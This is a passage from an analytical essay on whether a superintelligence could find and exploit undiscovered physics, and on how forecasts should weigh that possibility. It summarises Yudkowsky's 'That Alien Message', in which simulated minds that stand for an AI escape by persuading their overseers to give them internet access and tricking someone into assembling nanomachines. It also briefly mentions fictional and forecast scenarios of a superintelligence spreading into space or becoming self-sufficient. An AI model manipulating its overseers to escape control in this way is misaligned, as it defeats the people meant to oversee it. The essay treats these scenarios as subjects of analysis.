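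Civilisations may well be that rare. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, combines the uncertainties about how often life and intelligence arise, some of which span many orders of magnitude. After accounting for the lack of any sign of other civilisations, it puts the chance that we are alone in the observable universe at between 39% and 85%. Suppose the chance was 40% before anyone looked. Then even if every civilisation with faster-than-light travel would have come here, the silence cuts the odds that such travel is possible by a factor of at most 2.5. A starting probability of 10% would fall to about 4%.

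The evidence may be weaker than that. Visitors might be here without our noticing, or might prefer to stay at home, though every civilisation would have to make the same choice. If civilisations usually settle the planets they reach, people could have evolved only on a planet that had been missed, so we would see an empty sky whether or not faster travel is possible. Faster travel might also be possible but take too many resources or be too hard to discover, in which case the true limit would be high even though no one had visited. The lack of visitors from the future is even weaker evidence, because most time machines in general relativity could not take anyone back to before the machine existed.

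New sources of energy would be visible from much further away, because a civilisation that used a lot of energy would have to get rid of the heat. In 2015 astronomers searched infrared images of about 100,000 galaxies and found none that gave off more than 85% of its starlight as waste heat. A civilisation that could make energy from nothing might produce far more heat than its stars do, but the search would have missed one that used only as much energy as a single star emits.

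## Whether a superintelligence could find and use new physics

A law that would raise the limit on technology is useless until somebody finds it and builds something that depends on it. That takes four steps, which the history of nuclear fission illustrates.

1. **Evidence.** Somebody has to get results that fit the right theory and not its rivals. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome split uranium nuclei with neutrons in 1934 but thought it had made heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nuclei might be breaking into large pieces, and almost nobody took any notice. In December 1938 Hahn and Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in their uranium.
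2. **Theory.** Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out how a nucleus could split within days of hearing about the barium.
3. **A usable effect.** In the spring of 1939 physicists in Paris and New York showed that a splitting nucleus releases enough neutrons to keep a chain reaction going.
4. **Production at scale.** Fermi's first reactor ran at half a watt in December 1942. Less than two years later, engineers at Hanford, in Washington state, started up a reactor with a design power of 250 million watts. At its peak the wartime project employed about 125,000 people.

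A better physicist could have saved four years in interpreting Fermi's results, but little time in developing the theory. Production depended partly on how fast people could purify graphite and pour concrete, and good planning can speed up that work only so much.

Some discoveries were delayed by a missing theory and others by missing evidence. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit drifts faster than Newton's theory predicts, but the theory that explains the drift, general relativity, came 56 years later. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but physicists needed the Large Hadron Collider to find it, which they did in 2012. A superintelligence could have greatly shortened the wait for general relativity, but probably not the wait for the Higgs boson. How fast it could find new laws today depends mostly on whether the necessary evidence already exists.

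### What a few pictures can reveal

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known argument that a superintelligence might need very little evidence to discover new physics. In a world where the average person is far cleverer than in ours, stars begin to change in brightness, one each second, in a pattern that carries a message. After six weeks, people have received about four million bits, which form a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. Another picture arrives every ten years. By the third, physicists have a theory that they barely change when later pictures arrive.

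Eventually people conclude that our universe is a simulation run by slow, not very bright aliens. They take over in three days of the aliens' time by persuading the aliens to give them internet access, reading the aliens' physics papers, and tricking somebody into mixing chemicals that assemble themselves into tiny machines.

The humans in the story stand for a superintelligence, and the aliens stand for us. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his data. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

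His standard for an ideal reasoner is *Solomonoff induction*. The reasoner considers every theory that a computer program could express, gives each a starting weight of 2^(−k), where k is the program's length in bits, and then discards theories that conflict with the data. No real computer could do this, because there are infinitely many programs to run, but it gives an upper limit on learning. One bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, so singling out a theory that takes k bits to write down needs about k bits of relevant data.

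Three high-definition webcam frames contain about 150 million bits before compression, which is plenty by that measure, since a program for general relativity might take a few thousand. But the bits have to be relevant, and the physicist who writes as titotal replied to Yudkowsky that many different theories fit a few frames of video equally well.

At 30 frames per second, an apple that starts falling in the first frame has dropped 5 millimetres by the second frame and 22 by the third, which is enough to estimate its acceleration. Newton's law also predicts that gravity weakens with height, but over 22 millimetres it weakens by only seven parts in a billion. Einstein's corrections are smaller still, and would move the apple by less than the width of an atom, which is far too little to see when one pixel might cover a millimetre.

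When two theories predict the same pixels, the data can't change their relative weights. If general relativity takes 1,000 more bits to write down than Newton's theory, its weight starts 10^301 times smaller, and that ratio stays the same until the reasoner observes something the two theories predict differently. Yudkowsky claimed only that the reasoner would consider general relativity. That is still possible, but a theory with so little weight would hardly affect the reasoner's plans.

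His defenders answer that the picture shows more than a falling object. Shadows and reflections carry information about light, and a theory of light could lead to relativity, as it did for Einstein. This is plausible for an ideal reasoner, but such a reasoner would also have to work out that it was looking through a camera, on a planet, at a piece of fruit. Those facts take far more bits to describe than the laws of physics do.

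Present machines are nowhere near this standard. In 2022 researchers trained a neural network on 30 years of positions of the Sun, planets and moons and recovered Newton's law of gravity, but they had already built Newton's laws of motion into the program.

A real AI could read about general relativity in a textbook, so for new physics it matters more whether existing data contain traces of unknown laws. Fermi's uranium data contained such traces, but for some laws they would be too faint to detect. Effective field theory suggests that physics at the energy where quantum gravity should become strong alters the Large Hadron Collider's ordinary results by about one part in 10^30. Random scatter in a count of N events is about √N, so detecting such a small change in a rate would take around 10^60 collisions. The collider has produced roughly 10^17, which is too few for even an ideal reasoner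 to detect the change.

### When the calculation takes too long

Solomonoff induction also assumes unlimited computing power, which no physical machine has. titotal argues that a superintelligence would often be unable to do the kind of calculation that physicists studying ceramic superconductors cannot do.

Even table salt is too complicated to model exactly. One unit of it, a sodium atom and a chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. Describing their joint quantum state on a coarse grid with ten points in each direction takes 1,000^28 numbers, or 10^84, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

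Approximations can be slow as well. Suppose that physicists want a material's band gap, the energy that an electron needs before it can carry current, which determines the colour of an LED. For N electrons, the running time of a common rough method grows like N³, and that of a more accurate one like N⁴. If the rough method takes a minute for 100 electrons on some machine, the times are approximately these:

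| Electrons | Rough method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

The rough method is often wrong by a factor of two. The more accurate one was still off by 11% for the band gap of zinc oxide, a simple crystal.

Candidate laws can also be hard to compute with. String theory, the leading attempt to combine gravity with quantum mechanics, allows perhaps 10^500 different kinds of universe, according to Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), and nobody knows whether ours is one of them. In 2006 Frederik Denef and Michael Douglas showed that even in a simplified model, finding a universe whose empty space has the right energy is an NP-complete problem, so a superintelligence could have the correct theory and be unable to confirm it.

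A problem that is hopeless in general can still be easy in the cases people care about. Predicting how an arbitrary chain of molecules folds is extremely hard in theory, but Dubach's *The Physics Department That Slowed Down* recounts that Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of 214 million proteins. AlphaFold learned from around 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over half a century.

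Engineers don't always need an accurate prediction either. They can make a material and measure its properties instead. In another of Dubach's examples, Microsoft and an American national laboratory screened 32.6 million materials by computer in about 80 hours and chose 18. Within nine months, they had a working battery that used 70% less lithium.

That is a good argument against the idea that intractable equations make engineering impossible. But it also supports titotal's more specific claim that a superintelligence could not design a complicated device purely by thought and expect it to work the first time. The calculation took days, but the laboratory work took months. An AI could shorten the laboratory work with better robots and more parallel experiments, but could not eliminate it.

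### Chaos and the limits of prediction

A more general argument about the limits of intelligence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, start from the fact that in a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a measurement starts at e₀ and grows as e₀ exp(λt), it reaches a size L after a time

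T = (1/λ) ln(L/e₀).

The length of a prediction grows only with the logarithm of the measurement's precision, so much better measurements extend it only slightly. If each bounce in a pinball machine multiplied the error in the ball's position by five, an error of a millionth of a metre would grow to a centimetre after about 6 bounces. An error the width of an atom, which is 10,000 times smaller, would take about 12. Quantum uncertainty prevents anyone from improving the measurement indefinitely, so even a superintelligence could not predict a long game.

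Readers of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* on the forum LessWrong replied that a good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it, without predicting the whole game. A superintelligence could likewise choose plans that do not depend on unpredictable events, and correct errors as they appear. Another commenter pointed out that this requires continuous control, since a chaotic system drifts off course as soon as the controller loses contact with it.

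The replies also point out that a machine could be far more capable than humanity and still have limits. One that could do the work of ten trillion clever people, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal, could not forecast next month's weather.

Chaos has little bearing on the search for new laws. Physicists learn about particles from the statistics of simple events repeated many times, and a chaotic system still obeys the same laws. Chaos matters more when engineers try to use an effect. The hot gas in a fusion reactor is turbulent, and nobody can predict its detailed motion for long. But Dubach describes how researchers at Princeton trained an AI that could forecast one damaging instability 300 milliseconds ahead, which was long enough to adjust the reactor and prevent it.

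### The cost of reaching higher energies

Finding evidence for new laws may be harder than any of these problems. The most direct way to look for heavy particles is to collide known ones at higher energies, and colliders are slow and expensive to build.

CERN, the European laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider, wants to build a successor in a new tunnel about 91 kilometres around. Its 2025 feasibility study describes two machines:

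| Collider | Energy per collision (TeV) | Possible start | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Hadron Collider | 13.6 | Running since 2008 | About 5 billion Swiss francs |
| Electron–positron collider in the new tunnel | 0.09 to 0.37 | Late 2040s | About 15 billion |
| Proton collider in the same tunnel | About 85 | 2070s | Roughly 20 billion more |

The electron–positron machine has a lower energy but makes much cleaner collisions, so physicists could use it to measure the Higgs boson precisely. China has designed a similar machine that would cost about 36 billion yuan (around 5 billion dollars), but the government left it out of its plan for 2026 to 2030.

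An AI could probably improve these schedules, perhaps by designing stronger magnets, automating construction or persuading governments to pay sooner. But even the proton collider would reach only about six times the energy of the present one.

The *Planck energy*, at which gravity between particles should become as strong as the other forces, is

√(ħc⁵/G) ≈ 1.2 × 10^28 electronvolts,

where G is Newton's constant. This is about 2 billion joules, as much as a full tank of petrol, in a single collision. The Large Hadron Collider falls short by a factor of roughly 10^15, so the proposed proton machine would cover less than one of the remaining fifteen orders of magnitude.

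With magnets of a given strength, the radius of a ring collider has to grow in proportion to the energy. A ring that reached the Planck energy with magnets as strong as the Large Hadron Collider's would need a radius of about 400 light years. Plasma accelerators, which use a wave in a hot gas to push particles forward, have boosted electrons by around 10^11 electronvolts per metre over short distances. At that rate, a Planck-energy machine would still be about 13 light years long. No known method comes close to what a superintelligence would need, though it might think of a much better one.

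New laws could also appear at far lower energies. Today's colliders couldn't produce a particle with a mass of 20 TeV, but the 85 TeV collider could. Nobody knows whether such a particle exists, and better reasoning alone can't settle the question if the particle has no effect on existing data.

### Cheaper experiments and data already collected

Very sensitive measurements can reveal heavy particles without making them. In 2023 physicists in Colorado used equipment that fitted in a laboratory to trap charged molecules and look for any lopsidedness in the electron's charge. The Standard Model predicts an amount far too small for this experiment to detect, while many theories with new particles predict more. The physicists found none, which limits several types of new physics above 10 TeV.

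Another search looks for a muon turning into an electron without producing neutrinos. Known physics makes this so rare that nobody should ever see it, so even a few clear cases would prove that known physics is incomplete. Such an experiment could be sensitive to particles with masses of thousands of TeV. According to Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026), one of 278 projects the US Department of Energy chose in July 2026 will use AI to help with this search.

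A small-scale experiment may also answer some questions about quantum gravity. In 2017 two groups proposed putting each of two tiny objects, with masses of about 10^-14 kilograms, in two places at once and checking whether gravity alone could entangle them. If it did, most physicists would conclude that gravity is a quantum force. The objects are far heavier than anything physicists have yet put in two clearly separate places, but the experiment would need better engineering, not a larger accelerator. The result would still leave open which theory of quantum gravity is right.

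Stored data could also contain surprises. The puzzle over the muon's magnetism largely disappeared when theorists did a better calculation, so a superintelligence in 2005 might have resolved it without waiting for Fermilab. But the detectors at the Large Hadron Collider record only about one in ten thousand of the 40 million crossings of proton bunches that occur each second, so any signs of a new particle in the rest are lost.

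High-energy collisions also occur naturally. The most energetic cosmic rays hit the atmosphere with about fifty times the collision energy of the Large Hadron Collider. However, only about one per century arrives over each square kilometre of ground, and detectors record only the resulting shower of particles.

AI could speed up most of this work by choosing better experiments and analysing them more thoroughly. But a precision experiment can show that a heavy particle exists without producing a supply of it. For example, someone would still have to make the hypothetical catalyst for cold fusion in an accelerator or extract it from rocks.

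### What AI has done in physics so far

By late 2026 AI systems were doing theoretical calculations as well as leading physicists, and much faster. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes TheoPhysEval, a test created by Suvrat Raju of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru and colleagues. They asked physicists for unpublished results, so that no AI could have memorised the answers. Each of the 50 problems would take an expert about a day.

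In September, leading models solved about 60% of the problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then appeared to solve nearly 90%. When Raju's team showed Astra the official solutions to the rest, its replies attributed the discrepancies to human error, usually correctly. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50, at less than three dollars per correct answer. Raju does not plan a second version, because contributors had already supplied the hardest problems they could.

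Physicists now use AI systems in their research. A Turkish physicist reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had reproduced the core of his doctoral thesis in ten hours, work that had originally taken him a year and 500 pages of calculation. Andreas Karch, of the University of Texas at Austin, sends Astra one of his old papers a day, and it finds something to comment on in nearly all of them.

**Gluon amplitudes.** One of the first original results, from February 2026, was about gluons, the carriers of the strong force. A gluon can spin in either of two ways relative to its direction of travel, which physicists label plus and minus. According to textbooks, a process involving one minus gluon and any number of plus gluons has zero probability at the simplest level of approximation. A group of physicists found exceptions when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way, and calculated long formulas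 by hand for up to six gluons.

GPT-5.2 simplified them, spotted a pattern and proposed a short formula for any number of gluons. NE Herald reports that another version of the model worked on the problem for about 12 hours, reached the same formula and proved it. The physicists checked the formula against a standard method that builds up large processes from smaller ones. The exceptions occur only if momenta are complex numbers or spacetime has two dimensions of time, so no collider could observe them directly.

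Anthropic (2026) noted that the humans found the main physical result, the existence of the exceptions, and that the model's contribution was to simplify and generalise. That description was fair in February, but by the autumn models could take on much larger projects with less guidance.

In October OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the type of theory that describes the strong force. Physicists normally calculate with it by using approximations, such as replacing space and time with a grid of points. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026) explains that these approximations work well, but that nobody had proved there was an exact theory behind them that satisfied a precise list of axioms. In a 1,147-page proof, OpenAI's model showed that there is one for the force-carrying particles alone, in four dimensions.

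*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) describes how five experts checked the proof. A computer can confirm that every step in a formal proof is valid, but people still have to decide whether the theorem matches its announcement. OpenAI's first version was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills. The experts wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that the proof did not properly credit earlier work.

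The result changed no experimental prediction. Physicists had been using the theory for half a century, and according to Huxiu, Karch commented that only mathematically fussy people had been worried. Much the same applies to OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that around 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to show that the equations sometimes break down under extreme conditions. The equations treat water as perfectly smooth, but real water consists of molecules, so the breakdown does not reveal a new law of nature.

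**Designs for experiments.** AI has also helped with the search for evidence. Algorithms from Mario Krenn's group at the Max Planck Society in Germany have designed gravitational-wave detectors that should outperform the best human designs. Another of the group's designs let physicists violate a Bell inequality with photons that were not entangled, although such tests usually rely on entangled particles. Dubach quotes Krenn as saying that an algorithm found in a few hours what the team had failed to find in weeks. But gravitational-wave detectors can have arms several kilometres long, and nobody has yet built any of the new ones.

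### Whether AI has discovered a new law

All these results either follow from known theories or suggest better ways to test them. No AI has yet discovered a fundamental law of nature. Huxiu reports that the number of papers on high-energy theory grew by about 30% in a year, but that physicists have not credited AI with a major physical discovery in any of them.

The closest established case to an AI discovering new fundamental physics came in 2025, when physicists at Emory University, in Atlanta, trained a neural network on the paths of dust particles floating in a plasma. The network measured the forces between the particles with over 99% accuracy and showed that some common assumptions were wrong, including one about how a particle's charge depends on its size. People described this as new physics, and it did add to knowledge of dusty plasmas. But the forces come from ordinary electromagnetism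 acting through a complicated gas, so the discovery does not change the limits that known physics sets on technology.

A more ambitious attempt came on 25 November 2026, when Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford, published a proposal for a theory of quantum gravity after months of work with GPT-6 Astra. The model had helped with several calculations and proofs. Huxiu reports that the exchange used about 400 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Nobody can currently test the proposal, so it is only a candidate for a new law, although some people online announced that AI had found the theory of everything.

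At a conference in March, Matthew Schwartz of Harvard predicted that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years, and compared people trying to find a theory of everything to cats trying to understand chess. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, objected that "asking questions is the essence of being a good physicist", and that so far only people do it well. Both nonetheless expected that AI might learn to ask good questions within a decade (Chua, 2026, *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*).

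Schwartz has since become more confident. According to Huxiu, he expects AI to write complete papers by the summer of 2027, including most of the creative steps, and to be beyond human understanding a year later. Some physicists whom Scott Aaronson knows think AI progress in their field is only 6 to 12 months behind mathematics. The quick rise in TheoPhysEval scores from 60% to 98% makes their estimate credible for calculation.

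Experimental evidence may not improve at the same speed. Daniel Harlow of MIT points out that a computer can verify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody can verify a theory of quantum gravity in the same way. Karch thinks the field has plenty of ideas but too few experiments. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is generally optimistic about what AI can do for science, but he has described particle physicists as "limited by data from particle accelerators" and doubted that superintelligence would make them drastically better.

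They are probably right about quantum gravity, because the energies involved are extreme. The case is weaker for dark matter or new particles at tens of TeV, because a clever experiment or a neglected result could settle those questions much sooner than a giant collider. Even then, a correct theory might not lead to any device. 4gravitons makes this point about the film *Interstellar*, in which a theory of quantum gravity lets people lift enormous spaceships off the Earth. A real theory of quantum gravity would describe what happens inside black holes, which doesn't suggest a way to make a spaceship lighter.

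## How much weight unknown physics should carry in forecasts of superintelligence

Useful new physics may never arrive, or may arrive too late to matter. How much weight a forecast should give it depends on whether the forecaster claims that a superintelligence could do something or could not.

A forecaster needs only one workable method to show that a superintelligence could do something, and can often find one using known physics. Epoch AI uses this logic to avoid having to model minds smarter than ours. If a billion AIs, each as good as the top human experts, could develop molecular machines within a few years, then a billion much smarter AIs could too, even if nobody can say how they would think.

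The argument doesn't work in reverse, because even if the billion expert-level AIs would fail, smarter ones might succeed by using a method nobody has considered or a law nobody has found. To show that a superintelligence could not do something, a forecaster has to rule out every method. That requires an upper bound on technology, which an undiscovered law might prove wrong.

### Calculations that rule something out

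Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied a similar problem with scientific estimates of very small risks. If experts put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, their figure assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it does. The second term is then one in a million, which is a thousand times the experts' figure. It would still be one in a million if the experts had called the catastrophe impossible, because that would only make the first term zero.

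It is reasonable to assume that one argument in a thousand is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also discuss a safety study for a collider at Brookhaven, whose argument took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10^-40 that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole, but nobody can be that sure that an argument is correct.

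Independent arguments for the same conclusion strengthen it, because they would all have to fail for it to be wrong. The collider's safety case had several. Physicists expected any small black hole to evaporate, and if it didn't, similar ones made by cosmic rays should already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Many unrelated experiments similarly support the speed of light as a limit.

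An upper bound can also prove too low without any new physical law. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would stay inert, but neutrons split it, which produced more material for fusion.

Ord and colleagues contrast this with Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. They attribute his error to heat from radioactivity, which was unknown at the time. But in 1895 Kelvin's former assistant John Perry pointed out that a partly fluid interior would allow an age of billions of years, so the error came largely from how Kelvin applied known physics. Kelvin's similar figure for the age of the Sun is a better example of a missing law, since nobody then knew about nuclear fusion.

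### A simple model

Let p be the chance that known physics suffices for some outcome by a given date, meaning that the known laws allow it and a superintelligence manages it in time. Let q be the chance that usable new physics exists, and that a superintelligence finds it and deploys it by the same date. New physics makes a difference only if known physics is not enough, so the total chance is

p + (1 − p)q.

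Suppose there is a 30% chance that a suitable law exists, a 20% chance of finding it if it exists, and a 10% chance of deploying it in time once found. These figures are invented and cover a period of a few decades. The chance that all three happen is q = 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

| Chance that known physics suffices (p) | Added by new physics | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.0012 | 0.8012 |
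| 0.1 | 0.0054 | 0.1054 |
| 0.001 | 0.0060 | 0.0070 |
| 0 | 0.0060 | 0.0060 |

Nobody can estimate p to within 0.0012, so a forecaster can ignore new physics in the first row. Even in the second row it makes little difference. In the third row it raises the chance sevenfold, which would matter to anyone who had assured others that the chance was one in a thousand. The last row covers outcomes, such as signalling faster than light, that the known laws forbid and only new physics could allow.

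The model leaves out undiscovered laws that would rule out capabilities. If r is the chance that such a law blocks the known method, the first term becomes p(1 − r). With p = 0.8, an r of only 0.0015 would cancel everything that new physics adds. For chips and solar cells, r is probably much smaller, because physicists have tested the laws of ordinary matter thoroughly. For a power plant that runs on Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed, r could easily be larger.

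### How the time allowed changes the answer

A law of nature either exists or doesn't, however long anyone spends looking for it. The chances of finding and deploying it do depend on time. Some more invented figures:

| Time allowed | Exists | Found | Deployed | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| A few decades | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| A million years | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.24 |

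AI might raise some of the figures in the first row. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that speed, the first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. But they expect less acceleration where experiments are slow or expensive, as in high-energy particle physics. AI might therefore speed up deployment much more than discovery. If the chance of deployment in five years rose to 0.5 and the chance of discovery stayed at 0.05, q would be 0.0075, still under 1%.

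Over a million years, p also rises if the known laws allow the outcome, because a civilisation that lasts that long will probably achieve it. That leaves almost nothing for new physics to add. If the known laws forbid the outcome, p stays at zero and the total rises from 0.0003 to 0.24. A long horizon therefore makes new physics more important mainly for outcomes that are impossible, or hopelessly difficult, under the known laws.

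Multiplying the three factors is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier ones have come true. The last factor is therefore the chance of deploying a law that a superintelligence has just discovered, which may differ a lot from the share of all physical laws that turned out to be useful. Laws with strong effects on ordinary matter are the easiest to use, but physicists have probably found those already.

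Both p and q also depend on how capable the AI is. Suppose it is equally likely to turn out strong or weak. If it is strong, p is 0.98 and q is 0.012, and if it is weak, p is 0.62 and q is zero. The averages are still 0.8 and 0.006, but new physics now adds only ½ × 0.02 × 0.012 = 0.00012, a tenth of the earlier figure, because the AI that is more likely to discover new laws is also less likely to need them.

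Yudkowsky warns of the opposite error, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a modest probability. Three stages aren't many, but if each guess for the few-decades case could be off by a factor of three, q could be anywhere from 0.0002 to 0.16. If q were 0.16, new physics would add 0.03 to a forecast with p = 0.8 and more than double one with p = 0.1.

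### Forecasts that rely on known physics

The best-known forecasts of what a superintelligence would build mostly don't rely on new laws of physics. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about a superintelligence that eventually spreads into space. In the book's online supplement, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* explains that they find it hard to predict exactly which technologies it would use, but easier to predict that those technologies would run close to the limits of physics. The story includes artificial versions of the cell's protein factories, reactors that burn hydrogen taken out of stars, and computers powered by a star's whole output, all of which use known physics.

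Another page of the supplement, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, adds that people can predict the chess program Stockfish will beat them without being able to predict its moves. A player surprised by a good move learns something new about the consequences of rules they already knew. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction relies on the same kind of ignorance, about what known laws permit, so it would hold even if physicists had already found every law.

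The prediction about limits has much less evidence behind it than the prediction about chess, which is supported by Stockfish's enormous record of wins. Technologies also differ in how close they can get to their limits. The best solar cells are already within a factor of two of theirs, while nobody has a workable design for a computer anywhere near Lloyd's maximum. Yudkowsky and Soares add that it doesn't matter exactly how close a superintelligence gets. That is reasonable, because most of the machines in their story would be formidable even at a small fraction of the limit.

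Epoch AI quotes Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, as predicting that after a year or two, a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". In *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* (80000_Hours, 2026), she sees a good chance that AI will have produced the equivalent of 10,000 years of progress by 2050.

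As far as anyone knows, the laws of physics allow fast spacecraft. Accelerating a one-tonne probe to 99% of the speed of light would take at least 5.5 × 10^20 joules, almost as much energy as the world uses in a year. A forecast that this will happen within two years is doubtful because the power supply and the launcher would have to be built in that time. New physics would hardly make the forecast more plausible, because two years is also very little time to discover a new law and put it to use.

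Others expect a superintelligence's inventions to look familiar because they would obey the same laws as ours. Its factories would still need energy from sources such as sunlight or nuclear fuel, and its engines would obey the second law of thermodynamics. Supporters of this view point to AlphaZero, a program that in 2017 taught itself chess from the rules alone and came to play many openings people had used for centuries.

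Most of the limits would probably be familiar, but the inventions might not be. By 1930 physicists knew the fundamental laws that a mobile phone depends on, yet an engineer of the time would have found one almost as strange as someone in the eleventh century would have found an air conditioner. Chess also offers relatively few options. Go has far more possible positions, and AI programs have changed how professionals open that game. Engineering offers many more options than go.

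### Estimating one technology at a time

Epoch AI's proposal of July 2026 is to replace general arguments like these with estimates for particular technologies. Its authors, JS Denain and Anson Ho, were giving their own views, Epoch AI notes, and not those of the whole organisation. They think forecasters have worked hard on how capable AIs might become but have neglected how difficult specific inventions are. Their method has three steps:

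1. Choose a technology and define it precisely. An example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials, and launches them onwards at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State what the AIs can do. They might, for instance, be able to replace any remote worker, with each copy running on a single H100, an Nvidia chip.
3. Estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

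Denain and Ho prefer this to forecasts of economic growth, because an economy could grow a hundredfold without anyone building a starship. The nearest earlier work is exploratory engineering. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, for example, combined a 1980s probe design with a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe. But such studies rarely specify what AIs could contribute. Denain and Ho could think of only one public analysis that did, by Damon Binder, a physicist by training and a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving.

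In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder asks how quickly an economy run by robots could expand its solar power. The answer depends on the *energy payback time*, T, which is the time a system takes to produce the energy used to make it. A panel that takes 100 million joules to make and yields 10 million a day has a payback time of ten days. If all its output goes into making more panels, the supply can grow at a rate of at most 1/T, so doubling takes at least T ln 2, or about seven days.

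Solar farms today take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them, largely because engineers build them to last for decades. Binder's design only has to last a year. The panel is a plastic film weighing 100 grams per square metre that machines roll out over the ground and staple down. A square metre takes 4.1 million joules to make and supplies an average of 40 watts, so it generates the energy used to make the film alone in just over a day. Including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines raises this to 10.4 days.

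The factories also take energy to build. If the economy grows at a rate λ per day, the average factory is only 1/λ days old, so it has had little time to repay that energy. Binder's equation for the fastest possible growth is

10.4λ + 154λ² = 1,

where the 154 represents the energy tied up in factories. This gives λ = 0.054, or a doubling every 13 days. Allowing for the time it takes to process materials and build the factories raises that to 16 days.

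Binder assumes no new physics and no molecular nanotechnology. The gaps in the design are ordinary engineering problems, such as a battery catalyst that has to last a year but has so far lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. He accepts that robots and computer chips, which have much longer supply chains, might grow more slowly than the power supply.

The calculation therefore removes one obstacle to an economy that doubles in weeks, but it does not show that the whole economy could grow that fast. A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows such an expansion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder (2026) makes a more modest claim for existing technology in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, concluding that a fully automated economy could double its output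 about once a year.

His figures also give a rough idea of how much an ideal energy source would help. He calculates that an economy using present production methods, with robots doing all the work, could grow at a maximum rate of 1.15 per year, doubling every seven months. If energy were free, the rate would rise only to about 1.5, or a doubling every five and a half months, because the economy would still have to make steel and machine tools. So even a perfect Q-ball power plant would speed up growth by only about 30%, unless it also led to better ways of making everything else.

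### Whether evidence could count against a forecast

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that explains evidence after the fact and never makes clear predictions in advance. The paper disputes their claim that AIs trained by present methods will have alien goals, and it doesn't discuss undiscovered physics. But the same objection applies when a forecaster uses undiscovered physics to dismiss known limits. If someone calculates that a predicted machine would need more energy than any known source could provide, the forecaster can reply that a superintelligence will discover new physics. That reply would work against any calculation, so nothing could count against the forecast.

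A single discovery would prove the claim that a useful undiscovered law exists. No number of failed searches could disprove it, but they can make it less likely. If the claim has a probability of 0.3, and a new experiment had an even chance of revealing the law if it existed, finding nothing lowers the probability to 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. A forecaster who states q in advance, for a particular outcome and date, and lowers it after such results is treating the possibility as an ordinary hypothesis.

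Cotra has made one forecast that people will be able to check. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she defined a "self-sufficient AI population" as AIs that could keep running and copying themselves if every human died. She thinks one might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Nobody will test the definition literally, but by 2036 it should be fairly clear whether machines can run mines, chip factories and power stations without people.

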